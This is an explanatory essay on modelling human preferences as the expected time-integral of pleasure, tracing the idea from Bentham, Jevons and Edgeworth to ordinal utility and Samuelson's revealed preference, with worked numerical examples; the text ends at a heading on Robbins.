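# Human preferences as a hedonic function: maximising the expected integral of pleasure over time

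## What does it mean to write preferences as a hedonic function?

A hedonic function gives each moment of a person's life a number for how pleasant or painful it is, with positive numbers for pleasure, negative numbers for pain, and zero for neither. According to an old theory in ethics and economics, such a function is enough to describe what a person wants. In this theory, people care about how good their experience feels and how long it lasts, and a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected total of pleasure minus pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the theory its best-known statement in 1789, and the economist Francis Edgeworth later pictured total pleasure as the area under a curve.

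Economists usually use "hedonic function" differently, to mean a formula that relates the price of a good to its features, as Triplett (2018) defines it in *Hedonic Functions and Hedonic Indexes*.

### From preferences to a formula

Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok as a holiday considers Cardiff more desirable. A utility function represents such preferences by always giving the preferred option a higher number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), this is possible for a finite list of options if the person can compare any two of them and her preferences do not run in a circle. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 300, 2 and 1. Either set works whether she ranks Cardiff first because she expects to enjoy it most or because she has promised to visit her aunt there.

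The hedonic model goes further by specifying where the numbers come from. Every moment has an instant utility, which is the pleasure or pain of that moment. If instant utility over an afternoon is plotted against time, the afternoon's total utility is the integral of the curve, which is the area between the curve and the zero line, with area below the line counted as negative. Where the curve is flat, the area is the level multiplied by the duration, so three hours at level 4 come to 12.

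Most acts can turn out in more than one way, so the model uses a probability-weighted average. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. For example, an even chance of 10 or 0 has an average of 5. When the values are utilities, this average is the expected utility.

Put together, the value of an act is:

V(a) = E[∫ h(x(t)) dt | a]

The symbols have these meanings:

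- a is an act, one of the options open to the person;
- t is time, which runs from the moment of choice to the end of whatever the act affects;
- x(t) is the person's situation at time t, including anything that bears on how she feels, such as tiredness, memories and expectations;
- h is the hedonic function, so h(x(t)) is her instant utility in that situation;
- ∫ … dt adds up instant utility over time, which gives the total utility of one way things could go;
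- E[… | a] averages those totals over all the ways things could go if she does a, each weighted by its probability.

The person who follows the model chooses the act with the largest V.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman has an afternoon free. Act A is tea with a friend, which gives her three hours at level 4 for certain. Act B is a sailing trip, with an even chance of enough wind to sail. If there is enough wind, she gets two hours at level 10 and then one cold hour at −2 on the way home, a total of 18. If there isn't, she sits in the harbour for three hours at level 1, a total of 3.

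V(A) = 3 × 4 = 12

V(B) = ½ × 18 + ½ × 3 = 10.5

She should have tea (A). Sailing (B) offers the best single hour and the best possible afternoon, but a 50 per cent chance of wind is too low to justify choosing it. She should sail only if the probability of wind is above 60 per cent.

### What kind of numbers does the model need?

The comparison of 12 with 10.5 is only as reliable as the levels used to calculate those numbers. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

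An ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of the hardness of minerals, gives only a ranking, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. If the levels −2, 1, 4 and 10 were merely ordinal, the woman could write 20 in place of 10. The order would stay the same, but V(B) would rise to 20.5 and sailing would be the clear choice. A ranking of moments is therefore not enough, and the model also needs a measure of how much better a good hour's sailing is than an hour's tea.

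Interval scales supply this. On an interval scale, the sizes of differences have meaning, while the unit and the zero are conventions. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, record the same differences in temperature but start from different zeros, and it makes no sense to call 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C. One can multiply every value by the same positive number and add any constant. Adding 2 to every level in the example raises V(A) to 18 and V(B) to 16.5. Both acts gain 6 because both last three hours, so tea still has the higher value.

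When acts differ in length, adding a constant to every pleasure level can reverse the choice between them, even though it changes nothing of substance on an interval scale. Let act C be a mildly pleasant walk of five hours at level 2. Its total is 5 × 2 = 10, which ranks it below tea at 3 × 4 = 12. If we add 2 to every level, the walk comes to 5 × 4 = 20 and tea to 3 × 6 = 18, so the walk ranks higher.

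The cause is that the walk lasts two hours longer than tea, and the formula assigns zero to those two hours when the woman has tea. If she spent them at the old zero level, and that level also rose by 2, tea plus the two extra hours would total 22, still 2 more than the walk. So anyone who compares episodes of different lengths has to decide which level of experience is worth exactly as much as no experience. A scale that is cardinal only in the sense that its differences are meaningful does not determine that level.

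Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, argue that duration determines the zero level of pleasure. An episode of no length has no hedonic value, so zero is the level at which an episode of positive length is worth the same as one of no length. This puts h on a ratio scale, where only the unit is arbitrary, as with length in feet or inches. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, instead identify zero by how a moment feels. They compare pleasure with temperature, since a moment can feel neither pleasant nor unpleasant, just as water can feel neither hot nor cold to the hand. The model requires both approaches to pick out the same level, but they might not, because a person could find an hour neither pleasant nor unpleasant and still be glad to have had it.

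We can avoid the problem by averaging pleasure over time instead of totalling it. *Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) defines a person's objective happiness over a period as the average of instant utility. Tea then scores 4 and the walk 2, and adding a constant to both cannot change their order. But an average ignores how long the pleasure lasts, so ten minutes at level 4 score the same as ten years at level 4. That may be acceptable in a measure of how happy a period was, but it makes the average a poor guide to choosing between two periods. Kahneman also holds that the value of an episode is the integral of instant utility, not the average.

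Even a ratio scale leaves the unit of pleasure arbitrary, so V can compare only one person's options. Skyrms and Narens point out that if Peter's and Paul's units are both arbitrary, the sum of their pleasures is meaningless, because changing one person's unit can reverse which option has the larger sum.

### Three assumptions

The formula assumes that a single number can describe each moment. A moment may contain a good meal, a sore knee and a worry about money, and h has to reduce all of it to one figure. Bentham thought that pains simply subtract from pleasures. Skyrms and Narens raise the possibility that someone might prefer a pleasure with a little pain in it to the pure pleasure. The model allows for this, because h may combine the ingredients of a moment in any way. But it cannot represent a moment with two values that no one can put on the same scale.

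It also assumes that the values of moments add up over time, so their order doesn't matter. Two hours at 10 followed by one at −2 are worth the same as one hour at −2 followed by two at 10. Wanting dessert at the end of a meal seems to contradict this. Skyrms and Narens reply on Bentham's behalf that serving dessert first changes how much pleasure each course gives, so the levels differ as well as their order. Addition also requires separability, meaning that the ranking of what happens in one period does not depend on what happens in the others. Since the formula contains no discount for delay, an hour of pleasure next year counts as much as an hour today.

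Finally, the model averages over possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. The sailing trip will give the woman either 18 or 3, never the average of 10.5, and she might reasonably want to guard against the 3 more than its probability warrants. The formula leaves no room for this caution, except where dread of a dull afternoon is itself unpleasant and so already lowers h. Skyrms and Narens follow Bentham in taking the expectation, though they acknowledge that this step is open to dispute.

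Someone can accept any one of these assumptions and reject the others. For example, a person who thinks that pleasure adds up over time may still refuse to choose between gambles by their average outcome.

### Do people maximise V, should they, or do they only choose as if they did?

People have made three quite different claims with this one formula, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

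The boldest claim is that people do maximise V. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of notes on decision theory, classes this as a form of psychological hedonism, the view that nothing ultimately motivates people except their own pleasure and pain. Evidence can count against this claim, but, as Kahneman and colleagues insist, only if someone measures h separately from the choices that h is supposed to explain.

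A different claim is that people should maximise V, whether or not they do. Bentham held both views. In a passage quoted by Kahneman and colleagues, he wrote that pleasure and pain show "what we ought to do, as well as determine what we shall do". Kahneman and colleagues do not go that far. Their rule for adding up moments applies only where a separate value judgement has established that experience is a relevant standard for judging the outcome. The claim that a person should maximise her own pleasure also differs from ethical hedonism, which holds that pleasure and pain are the only things that matter morally in themselves, whoever feels them. V counts only one person's pleasure and pain.

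The weakest claim is that a person's choices can be represented as if she maximised V. She need not calculate anything or think about pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "represented" in this sense. If a function gives higher numbers to preferred options, anyone with those preferences acts as though she were maximising it. This requirement is easy to meet for a utility function in general but much harder for V, because her choices must fit an average of sums of momentary values.

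An example from Kahneman and colleagues separates the claims. A man with severe amnesia owns two toasters. The left one gives him a painful shock each time he takes out the toast, but he forgets by the next morning and uses either toaster indifferently. His decision utility, the weight that outcomes have in his choices, is the same for both toasters, but his experienced utility, the pleasure or pain that outcomes bring him, is lower for the left one. A utility function that assigns the two toasters equal values represents his choices correctly. But he fails to maximise pleasure whenever he uses the left one, and anyone who thinks he should maximise it would tell him to throw that toaster away.

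Adjusting h until the model fits people's choices makes its psychological claim impossible to refute, but only because the claim is no longer about pleasure. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a mother who knowingly takes on hardship for the sake of her children. If we assigned high values of h to her hours of hardship, the formula might match what she does, but h would then measure what she is willing to choose rather than how her life feels.

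The fact that a person's choices fit a formula does not alone give her a reason to keep following it. Stefánsson observes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use expected utility theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg deny that representation theorems can justify the prescriptive use.

### Instinctive preferences and extrapolation

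An instinctive preference is an unreflective like or aversion, such as a liking for sweet food or an aversion to touching a hot pan. Kahneman and colleagues describe pleasure as a "go" signal that keeps an animal doing something useful, and pain as a "stop" signal that interrupts something harmful, such as putting weight on an injured foot. Some instinctive preferences are learned. People come to like coffee, chilli peppers and opera, and afterwards they like them without having to think about it. A decision to keep a promise or to save for old age is usually not instinctive, because the person reaches it by considering reasons.

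Instinctive preferences are the natural place to look for a hedonic function. An observer could record what people approach and avoid, how long they stay, and how much of one thing they will tolerate to get another, then look for the h that best fits the record. That h would describe the foods, temperatures, company and minor injuries that people had actually experienced.

Extrapolation means applying a function to cases outside the range from which it was inferred. This further assumes that h keeps the same shape there. Suppose an observer has only ever watched people eat the first half of a meal. Each mouthful has been about as pleasant as the last, so a flat line fits his observations well. If he extends the line to a meal five times as long, he will predict five times the pleasure. But as Kahneman and colleagues note, the pleasure of food normally falls to zero or below when people keep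 eating after they are full. A curve that stays flat and then drops would have fitted his observations equally well, and he could not have determined which to use by studying the first half of the meal more carefully. He can correct his mistake about food by watching people keep eating after they are full, but he can't make a similar observation for a situation that nobody has yet lived through.

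## How did pleasure become a quantity to be added up over time?

Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) lists what makes one pleasure worth more than another. The list includes almost every component of V but doesn't combine them into a formula. The English economist William Stanley Jevons quoted the list in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) and then expressed part of it mathematically.

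### Bentham's list

Bentham began with the value of a single pleasure to one person, which depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity, meaning how soon it will come. He added fecundity, the chance that it will lead to more pleasures, and purity, the chance that it won't lead to pains. An evening's drinking may do well on intensity and duration but badly on purity, because of the headache next morning. Finally, he included extent, the number of people affected.

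To judge an act's effect on a person, Bentham added up the values of all the pleasures and, separately, all the pains. If the pleasures outweigh the pains, the act tends to be good for that person on the whole.

Intensity corresponds to h in the formula for V, duration to the time over which V integrates, and certainty to the probabilities. Fecundity and purity need no terms of their own, because V already includes the later pleasures and pains that an act causes, such as a headache. Extent has no counterpart, since V concerns one person. Propinquity does not fit, because Bentham let the nearness of a pleasure affect its value, whereas V gives an hour of pleasure next year the same weight as an equally pleasant hour today.

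The list also lacks a rule for combining its items. The value of a pleasure rises with its intensity and duration, but that alone doesn't settle whether one hour at double intensity is worth two ordinary hours.

### Jevons's curve

Jevons presented *Brief Account of a General Mathematical Theory of Political Economy* to the British Association in 1862, and the Statistical Society's journal printed it in 1866. The paper gave feeling two dimensions, intensity and duration, and noted that several earlier writers had done the same. Jevons multiplied intensity by duration, or integrated intensity over time where it varied. Total utility in V is calculated the same way.

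In the book Jevons explained the integral for readers with little mathematics. He asked them to imagine that intensity changes only at the end of each minute, so that the pleasure in each minute can be drawn as a rectangle, and then to make the intervals shorter and shorter. Suppose a pleasure fades steadily from level 10 to nothing over ten minutes. If the height of each rectangle is the level at the start of that minute, the areas add up to 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. With half-minute intervals the total is 52.5, and with six-second intervals it is 50.5. As the intervals shrink towards zero, the total approaches the exact area, 50.

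Pain counts as negative. Jevons took his test of when a pleasure and a pain are equal in size from the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, who held that they are equal when the pleasure exactly soothes the pain, much as a quantity of acid neutralises a quantity of alkali. The test works only for feelings that cancel, and a man with a toothache who enjoys a concert may feel both the pleasure and the pain all evening.

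Jevons multiplied the intensity of pleasure by its duration, stating without argument that two days of the same happiness are twice as desirable as one. Later theorists looked for conditions on a person's comparisons that would justify such numbers, and Skyrms and Narens hold that a theorem stating such conditions is possible for pleasure.

### Waiting and uncertainty

A woman who books a summer holiday in January may enjoy looking forward to it for months. V counts that enjoyment in the months when she feels it, and counts the pleasure of the holiday in full when it comes. Jevons also thought that a future pleasure moves a person to act through the anticipation she feels now, and that this feeling is weaker than the pleasure itself.

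According to Jevons, the intensity of an anticipated feeling is some function of the future feeling and the time until it arrives. The intensity grows as the event approaches, slowly at first and then faster. An event a year away affects us about as much one day as the next, but an important event three days away is likely to affect us more with each day that passes. Jevons did not specify the function, and thought that it varied with character and with what he called the intellectual standing of a race. He believed that children and "the untutored savage" hardly felt the future at all.

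A person who acts on such feelings does not maximise V, because she gives distant pleasures too little weight. Edgeworth later described the reduction as a factor, q, by which Jevons multiplied a future pleasure. If q is 0.8 for pleasures a year away, a pleasure of 10 next year counts as 8 today. Edgeworth thought q would equal 1 only for a perfectly evolved mind. V has no discount, which is equivalent to setting q to 1.

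Jevons accounted for uncertainty by multiplying the quantity of each possible feeling by its probability. A day of pleasure with a one in ten chance of happening should count a tenth as much as a certain one. He defended this rule by arguing that an even chance of £100 is worth £50, because someone who buys many such chances at that price will almost certainly break even.

This is a weak argument for the rule because many decisions come only once, so there is no long run in which to break even. Also, if each extra pound brings less pleasure than the one before, an even chance of £100 brings less expected pleasure than £50 for certain, as Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 work on gambles implied. Jevons's rule gives the right answer here when applied to feelings, but his money example obscures this.

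By 1871 Jevons had the integral, the probabilities and the instruction to maximise, but he did not claim that they covered everything people care about. In the 1866 paper he set aside conscience, compassion and religion as "outstanding and disturbing forces", and in the book he said that economics deals with the lowest rank of feelings. A higher motive, such as a soldier's duty to his country, might outweigh a vast amount of discomfort. A single function h can allow for this by giving the higher feeling a very large number, unless no amount of discomfort would ever balance the duty.

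### From feelings to prices

People buy goods such as bread rather than pleasure itself, so Jevons soon moved from feelings to the things that cause them. He defined a thing's utility as the happiness it adds, and drew another curve with the quantity of a good on the horizontal axis instead of time.

If a day's food is divided into ten equal parts, losing one part does a person little harm. Losing another is worse, and by the time most of the food has gone he is close to starving. This can be drawn as a curve whose height at each point shows how much utility a little more food would add, while the area under it shows the utility of the whole quantity. If u is the utility of a quantity x, the height is du/dx. Jevons called this the final degree of utility, and economists now call it marginal utility. It explains why people set no value on water, even though they could not live without it,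 since they usually have so much that a little more would add almost nothing.

The same idea shows how to divide a good between uses. Suppose a family has 10 sacks of barley. Another sack adds 12 − x to the family's happiness if x sacks already go to bread, or 8 − y if y sacks already go to beer. The family is happiest when these two amounts are equal. With 7 sacks for bread and 3 for beer, another sack would add 5 in either use, so moving barley from one use to the other wouldn't make the family happier.

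Exchange follows the same logic. Suppose a farmer gives a butcher x sacks of corn for y sides of beef, and every sack trades at the same rate. The farmer keeps trading until a little more corn is worth exactly as much to him as the beef he would get for it, and the butcher does likewise. For each of them:

(marginal utility of corn) ÷ (marginal utility of beef) = y ÷ x

That gives two equations, one for each trader, and two unknowns, x and y. If 10 sacks trade for 5 sides, both men must value one more sack half as much as one more side.

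Neither equation includes anyone's total pleasure or how long it lasts. Jevons pointed out that one can know the height of a utility curve at some point without knowing the area under it. In his theory, total utilities matter when people trade things they cannot divide, such as a statue, and when someone wants to know how much the traders have gained. The height is enough to determine ordinary prices, but calculating V requires the area. In the preface to the 1879 edition, Jevons admitted that the relation between utility and time had caused him "great perplexity".

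Jevons also changed what counts as evidence of utility. Bentham had defined utility as the tendency of an object to produce pleasure or prevent pain. Jevons accepted this definition but made the person's own will the only test of what is useful, so anything a person desires and works for must have utility for him. This replaced experienced utility with decision utility. The two can differ, as with the man who keeps using the toaster that shocks him.

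### Edgeworth's integral and its unit

Jevons would not compare one person's pleasure with another's. One mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, he wrote, and nobody could discover it. Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), made exactly this comparison. He wanted to find the arrangement of society that would produce the greatest total happiness, and wrote that total as:

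∫∫∫ dp dn dt

Here dp is a just perceivable increment of pleasure, dn is one individual who can feel, and dt is an instant of time. The height of a person's curve at any instant is the number of just perceivable steps between zero and how she feels. Adding the heights over time gives the area under her curve, and adding the areas over people gives the total. Three friends who each spend two hours at level 4 contribute 3 × 2 × 4 = 24.

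When Edgeworth reprinted the article in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he took the time integral from the present into the indefinite future. For one person, it reduces to the integral inside V. It has no probabilities, so it gives the value of one course of events rather than of a gamble. Edgeworth also described people between pure egoists and pure utilitarians, who count a neighbour's pleasure as a fraction of their own, with the fraction shrinking as social distance grows.

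The unit came from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Its founder, the German scientist Gustav Fechner, built a scale of sensation whose unit was the smallest difference a person can notice. Suppose a man can just tell 100 grams from 103, but can't tell 200 grams from anything less than 206. On Fechner's scale both changes are one step, although one is twice as large in grams. Edgeworth applied this method to pleasure. Psychophysics also supported his view that extra wealth brings less and less pleasure, because in all the formulas psychophysicists had proposed, sensation grew more slowly than the stimulus.

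Edgeworth argued that every just perceivable step in pleasure should count the same. If a person preferred one step to another, he reasoned, the preferred step would have to be more pleasurable, but then it would contain at least two perceivable steps, not one. He admitted that this was no proof, and compared it to the principle that events we have no reason to distinguish are equally probable.

The argument assumes the point in question, that the value of a pleasure depends only on how many steps a person can distinguish. A just noticeable step in a mild pleasure might matter less to her than a just noticeable step in agony. The problem is greater when comparing people. If Ann can distinguish twenty levels of enjoyment and Ben can distinguish ten, Edgeworth's unit gives Ann's best moments twice the value of Ben's, even though she may only be better at telling her moods apart.

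Edgeworth replied to Jevons that comparing one's own pleasures at different times raises the same sort of difficulty as comparing different people's pleasures. He had a point, since nobody can experience this morning's pleasure and last summer's together. But a person has to weigh her own pleasures against one another to make choices, and she can do that without a common unit for different people's pleasures.

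To show what measuring pleasure would mean, Edgeworth imagined a hedonimeter, an instrument that continuously registers how much pleasure a person feels. Its pointer would fluctuate with the passions, hold steady during intellectual work, sink near zero for hours and sometimes jump. A photographic device would record the pointer's height on a moving surface, and the area under the trace would be the person's happiness over that time. Weymark (2024) found that others had imagined such instruments earlier. Edgeworth accepted that an hour by the clock might contain more feeling for one person than for another, or for the same person at different times, and suggested that the reading could take this into account. Nobody had such an instrument, so Edgeworth explained what a measurement of h would record but did not provide a way to make that measurement.

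### Who should receive the means of pleasure?

With a common unit, Edgeworth could ask how to divide wealth to maximise total pleasure. He said one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if she gets more pleasure both from any given amount of wealth and from any addition to it. He then imagined handing out wealth in small portions, each to whoever would gain the most pleasure from it. The people with the greatest capacity for happiness receive the first portions. As their gains shrink, the next group begins to receive some too.

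Using the numbers from the barley example, suppose Ann gains 12 − x in pleasure from another unit of wealth when she has x, Ben gains 8 − y when he has y, and they divide 10 units between them. An equal split gives Ann 47.5 and Ben 27.5, or 75 together. If Ann has 7 units and Ben 3, she gets 59.5 and he gets 19.5, or 79 together. The unequal division produces more total pleasure but leaves Ben with less. If the two had the same capacity for pleasure, equal shares would produce the most.

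This result is only conditional, but Edgeworth went on to suppose that capacity for pleasure and capacity for work both rise with evolution. He concluded that the most advanced should receive the most education and that people below a certain level should have no children, though he allowed for exceptions in practice. He also gave a utilitarian justification for the privileges of rank and of men over women, based on what he called "supposed differences of capacity". When someone objected that education might explain such differences, he answered that nobody could maintain this given what was known about heredity. But he held that in a famine even people of unequal capacity should have equal shares, because no refined pleasure could make up for another person's starvation.

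In *Review of Edgeworth's Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Jevons noticed that Edgeworth's argument tended towards a hierarchy of social ranks. He called the book one of the most difficult he had ever read, but thought that most of its conclusions would appeal to common sense. He did not repeat his objection to comparing minds, although these conclusions all depend on such comparisons.

Historians disagree about where the hierarchy came from. On Peter Newman's account, Edgeworth first had a happier utilitarianism, in his book of 1877, and later mixed it with eugenics. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, argues that the hierarchy was there from the start. In 1877 Edgeworth had already written a person's pleasure as

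π = k(f(y) − f(β))

where y is the stimulus she receives, β is the smallest stimulus that gives any pleasure, f is a function that rises ever more slowly, and k is her capacity for pleasure. He tied k to a being's place in the order of evolution. Mr. Pongo, a gorilla famous at the time, was therefore not to count for one in the total. Baccini holds that comparing species made it look natural to rank human groups in the same way.

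The 1877 formula supports Baccini's date, since it already includes unequal capacities. But in the same book Edgeworth wrote that he saw no case for unequal shares among what he called "the modern Aryan races", whose classes he took to be at nearly the same stage of evolution. The result is unequal only when k differs between people, and he had no measurements of k. He admitted in 1879 that some of his applications rested on supposed rather than ascertained differences. Integrating one person's pleasure over time doesn't require ranking people by their capacities.

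### Are letters measurements?

On 11 November 1871 the *Saturday Review* attacked Jevons's book in a review that Edgeworth quoted ten years later. The reviewer wrote that we can tell that one pleasure is greater than another, but that for mathematics it must also make sense to say that the pleasure of eating a steak is to the pleasure of drinking a glass of beer as five to four. To show that turning a plain statement into an equation adds nothing to it, the reviewer let G be Liberals' confidence in Gladstone and D Conservatives' confidence in Disraeli, and made Gladstone's time in office depend on an equation between them.

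Jevons's book answers this sort of criticism by arguing that a science can be mathematical without being exact. Astronomers treat the earth as a smooth spheroid, and the theory of the tides went far beyond any data that could test it. The book also argues that units only help us compare quantities, and that the mind can compare pleasures directly. Jevons conceded that a unit of pleasure is hard even to imagine, but thought we could observe the effects of pleasure. Physicists measure gravity by the swing of a pendulum, and Jevons wrote that "the will is our pendulum", whose movements are recorded in market price lists.

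These replies have some force for the theory of exchange. The farmer only has to judge whether a little more beef is worth a little more corn, not how many times better a steak is than a beer. But the pendulum analogy fails as a way of measuring pleasure. Physicists have a law that connects a pendulum's swing to gravity, and they can test it in other ways, while Jevons had no independent evidence connecting choice to pleasure. He quoted Bain's view that the resulting action alone determines which of two pleasures is greater, and on that view no choice could show that someone had picked the smaller one. Prices also reflect many people's purchases, so they don't reveal how any one person felt at a particular time, and Jevons himself thought that his laws would show up only in averages.

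Edgeworth answered by showing that an equation can be useful even if one can't put figures into it. If pleasure rises with wealth, but by less and less, one can prove without knowing the exact curve that people with equal capacities should have equal shares. He cited physicists who had worked out how balls move through a fluid knowing only that certain quantities decrease with distance.

But comparing two afternoons by V often requires the figures. If one afternoon is more pleasant than the other at every moment, it has the larger total on any scale, but if each is more pleasant for part of the time, the order of the levels isn't enough to tell which total is larger, as in the choice between tea and sailing.

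In Edgeworth's unit, the reviewer's "five to four" means that there are five just perceivable steps from zero to the pleasure of the steak for every four to that of the beer. This partly answers the objection, and would settle the matter if someone could count the steps. But Edgeworth conceded that atoms of pleasure are hard to tell apart, being "more continuous than sand, more discrete than liquid", and neither he nor Jevons gave a count for the steak or the beer.

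## Why did economists stop identifying utility with pleasure?

Economists found that they could explain what people buy without measuring pleasure or assuming that people seek it. They only needed to know which of two baskets of goods a person would rather have. Irving Fisher, an American, and Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian, worked this out in the 1890s, and the idea spread among English-speaking economists in the 1930s. "Utility" came to mean a set of numbers that represents a person's ranking, whatever her reasons for it.

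### Fisher's complaint

Edgeworth had measured pleasure in the smallest steps a person can perceive. Fisher, in *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices* (1892), objected that a physicist would be wrong to define the unit of force as the smallest muscular effort a person can feel. He wanted to define utility by its relation to goods.

Fisher started from the postulate that "each individual acts as he desires". If a man values 2 pounds of sugar as much as 10 yards of calico, they have equal utility for him. Fisher left it to psychologists to determine whether the desire comes from pleasure, duty or fear. On the hedonic theory, the last dollar a person spends on sugar buys as much pleasurable feeling as the last dollar she spends on dentistry. Fisher accepted this claim as an empty definition, but warned against treating it as a discovery about feelings. He called the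 word "utility" the heritage of Bentham and thought "desirability" would be less misleading.

Fisher also noted that a theory of prices doesn't need to compare two people's utilities, or to compare the marginal utility a person gets from one basket with what she would get from another. It doesn't need a total utility either, and if there is one, its zero is arbitrary. Fisher remarked that a hedonist could therefore hold, without contradicting economics, that life is mostly pain and that people merely keep it to a minimum. But V does need a fixed zero, as the choice between tea and the walk showed.

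### Two functions, one shopping basket

Suppose a woman spends £12 a week on tea at £1 a packet and coffee at £2 a packet. If she buys x packets of tea and y of coffee, her utility is:

U = xy

Her best affordable basket is 6 packets of tea and 3 of coffee, which gives U = 18. Buying 8 and 2, or 4 and 4, gives only 16. A basket of 9 and 2 would also give 18, so she ranks it equally with 6 and 3, and the two baskets lie on the same indifference curve.

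Now replace U with its natural logarithm:

W = log(xy) = log x + log y

The best basket now scores 2.89 instead of 18, and the two worse ones score 2.77 instead of 16. Since the logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does, W ranks all baskets in the same order as U. The indifference curves are therefore the same, and the woman makes the same choice under any budget.

The same holds for any increasing transformation F, because F(U) is higher for one basket than for another whenever U is. So no record of her purchases, however long, could show whether U, W or neither measures her pleasure.

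The two functions give different marginal utilities for tea. Under U, tea adds utility at a rate of y per packet, which is 3 at her chosen basket and stays the same as she gets more tea. Under W, the rate is 1/x, which is 1/6 at that basket and falls as she gets more. So Jevons's principle that marginal utility diminishes holds for W but not for U, although both describe the same shopper.

But the ratio of the marginal utilities is the same. It is 3 ÷ 6 under U and 1/6 ÷ 1/3 under W, and both equal ½, the price of tea divided by the price of coffee. A transformation F multiplies both marginal utilities by the same number, F′(U), which cancels when we divide one by the other. Jevons's equations of exchange used only such ratios, so they still hold without his unit of pleasure.

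### Pareto starts from the curves

Edgeworth had begun with utility and derived indifference curves from it. Pareto eventually reversed the order, as Mornati (2020) recounts in *Vilfredo Pareto*. In a December 1898 paper for a student society in Lausanne, he still began with the utility that people get from goods. Since nobody can measure it, he replaced it with a partly arbitrary index that rises and falls with utility. He later explained to the economist Maffeo Pantaleoni that he started from the indifference curves themselves. To find them, one asks a person which combinations of two goods are "exactly the same" to him, without asking why. One can then number the curves in any way that gives preferred curves higher numbers. The person will choose a point on the highest curve his circumstances allow.

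Pareto's 1898 paper still described people as pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain, and treated both as quantities. He argued that a quantity can exist even if no one can measure it. By 1900 he was interested only in the fact that people choose, and left aside their reasons.

According to Mornati, Pareto also limited the theory to choices among goods that come in measurable amounts, assumed that the order of consumption makes no difference, and separated choices that reflect a person's own tastes from choices made for their effects on others. His argument is strong within those limits, but it concerns the explanation of purchases, and a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient's pain still has to ask how bad the pain is.

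*The road not taken* (Bruni and Sugden, 2007) notes that economists before Pareto had based their theory on theoretical and experimental psychology. Bruni and Sugden argue that anyone who makes economics independent of psychology has to find a defensible boundary for economics. Pareto pointed to choices that people constantly repeat, a description that fits a household's weekly shopping better than the choice of a career.

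### Substitution without marginal utility

Pareto had developed much of his theory before he stopped treating utility as measurable, and he never fully revised it. Hicks and Allen (1934) set out to complete the revision in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*. They replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that would just compensate a person for losing a small unit of another.

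In the example, the woman with 6 packets of tea and 3 of coffee would give up a very small amount of tea for half as much coffee. As she gives up more tea, she needs more coffee for each packet to stay on the same curve: 0.6 of a packet for the first, 0.9 for the second and 1.5 for the third. Economists used this increasing rate of substitution in place of diminishing marginal utility, and it is the same for U and W.

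Edgeworth and Pareto had called two goods complementary if having more of one raises the marginal utility of the other. Tea and coffee are complementary under U but unrelated under W by this definition, so Hicks and Allen needed a new one.

### Preference revealed by purchases

Hicks and Allen still assumed that economists could know the rate at which a person can trade one good for another without becoming better or worse off. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson asked why anyone should trust introspection about these rates if it can't reveal utility. He proposed starting with purchases instead and putting conditions on them directly.

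The main condition is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a person buys basket a when she could have afforded a different basket b. The axiom states that she never buys b when she can afford a. In symbols, with p·a for the cost of basket a at prices p:

if she buys a at prices p, and p·b ≤ p·a, then whenever she buys b at prices p′, p′·a > p′·b

A man's purchases over two weeks can violate this condition. In the first week, tea costs £2 a packet and coffee £1, and he spends £10 on 4 packets of tea and 2 of coffee, although 2 of tea and 4 of coffee would have cost only £8. In the second week the prices are swapped, and he spends £10 on 2 of tea and 4 of coffee, although his first basket would now cost only £8. Each week he turns down a cheaper basket that he buys in the other week. No single utility function that rises with the amount of each good can account for both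 purchases.

That does not show he is irrational, since he may have got tired of tea. He could even be maximising V without a mistake, because h depends on his whole situation, including what he drank last week. The weak axiom tests whether a fixed ranking of weekly baskets fits his behaviour.

When there are three goods, passing the test does not guarantee such a ranking. For example, a woman might choose among three baskets: A has two packets of tea and one of coffee, B has two of coffee and one of cocoa, and C has two of cocoa and one of tea.

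| Week | Prices of tea, coffee, cocoa | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £3, £1, £3 | £7 | £5 | £9 | A |
| 2 | £3, £3, £1 | £9 | £7 | £5 | B |
| 3 | £1, £3, £3 | £5 | £9 | £7 | C |

Suppose a shopper buys A in a week when she could afford B, B in a week when she could afford C, and C in a week when she could afford A. No two weeks break the weak axiom, but her choices form a cycle, which the strong axiom rules out. In *The Demand Theory of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, Mas-Colell, Sonnenschein and Kihlstrom (1976) found infinitely many demand functions that satisfy the weak axiom but not the strong one. The strong axiom also requires a symmetry in how people substitute between goods. If the price of tea rises by a penny and a person gets just enough money to make up for it, her demand for coffee must change by as much as her demand for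 tea would after a compensated penny rise in the price of coffee.

Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* says Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change left the consumer better or worse off. Suppose prices change, and a woman can still exactly afford her old basket of goods but buys a different one. By her own ranking, she is no worse off than before.

Samuelson wanted to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and define preference by choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists have not followed him that far. They usually treat a preference as a mental ranking that guides choice, without assuming it measures pleasure.

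### Robbins on comparing people

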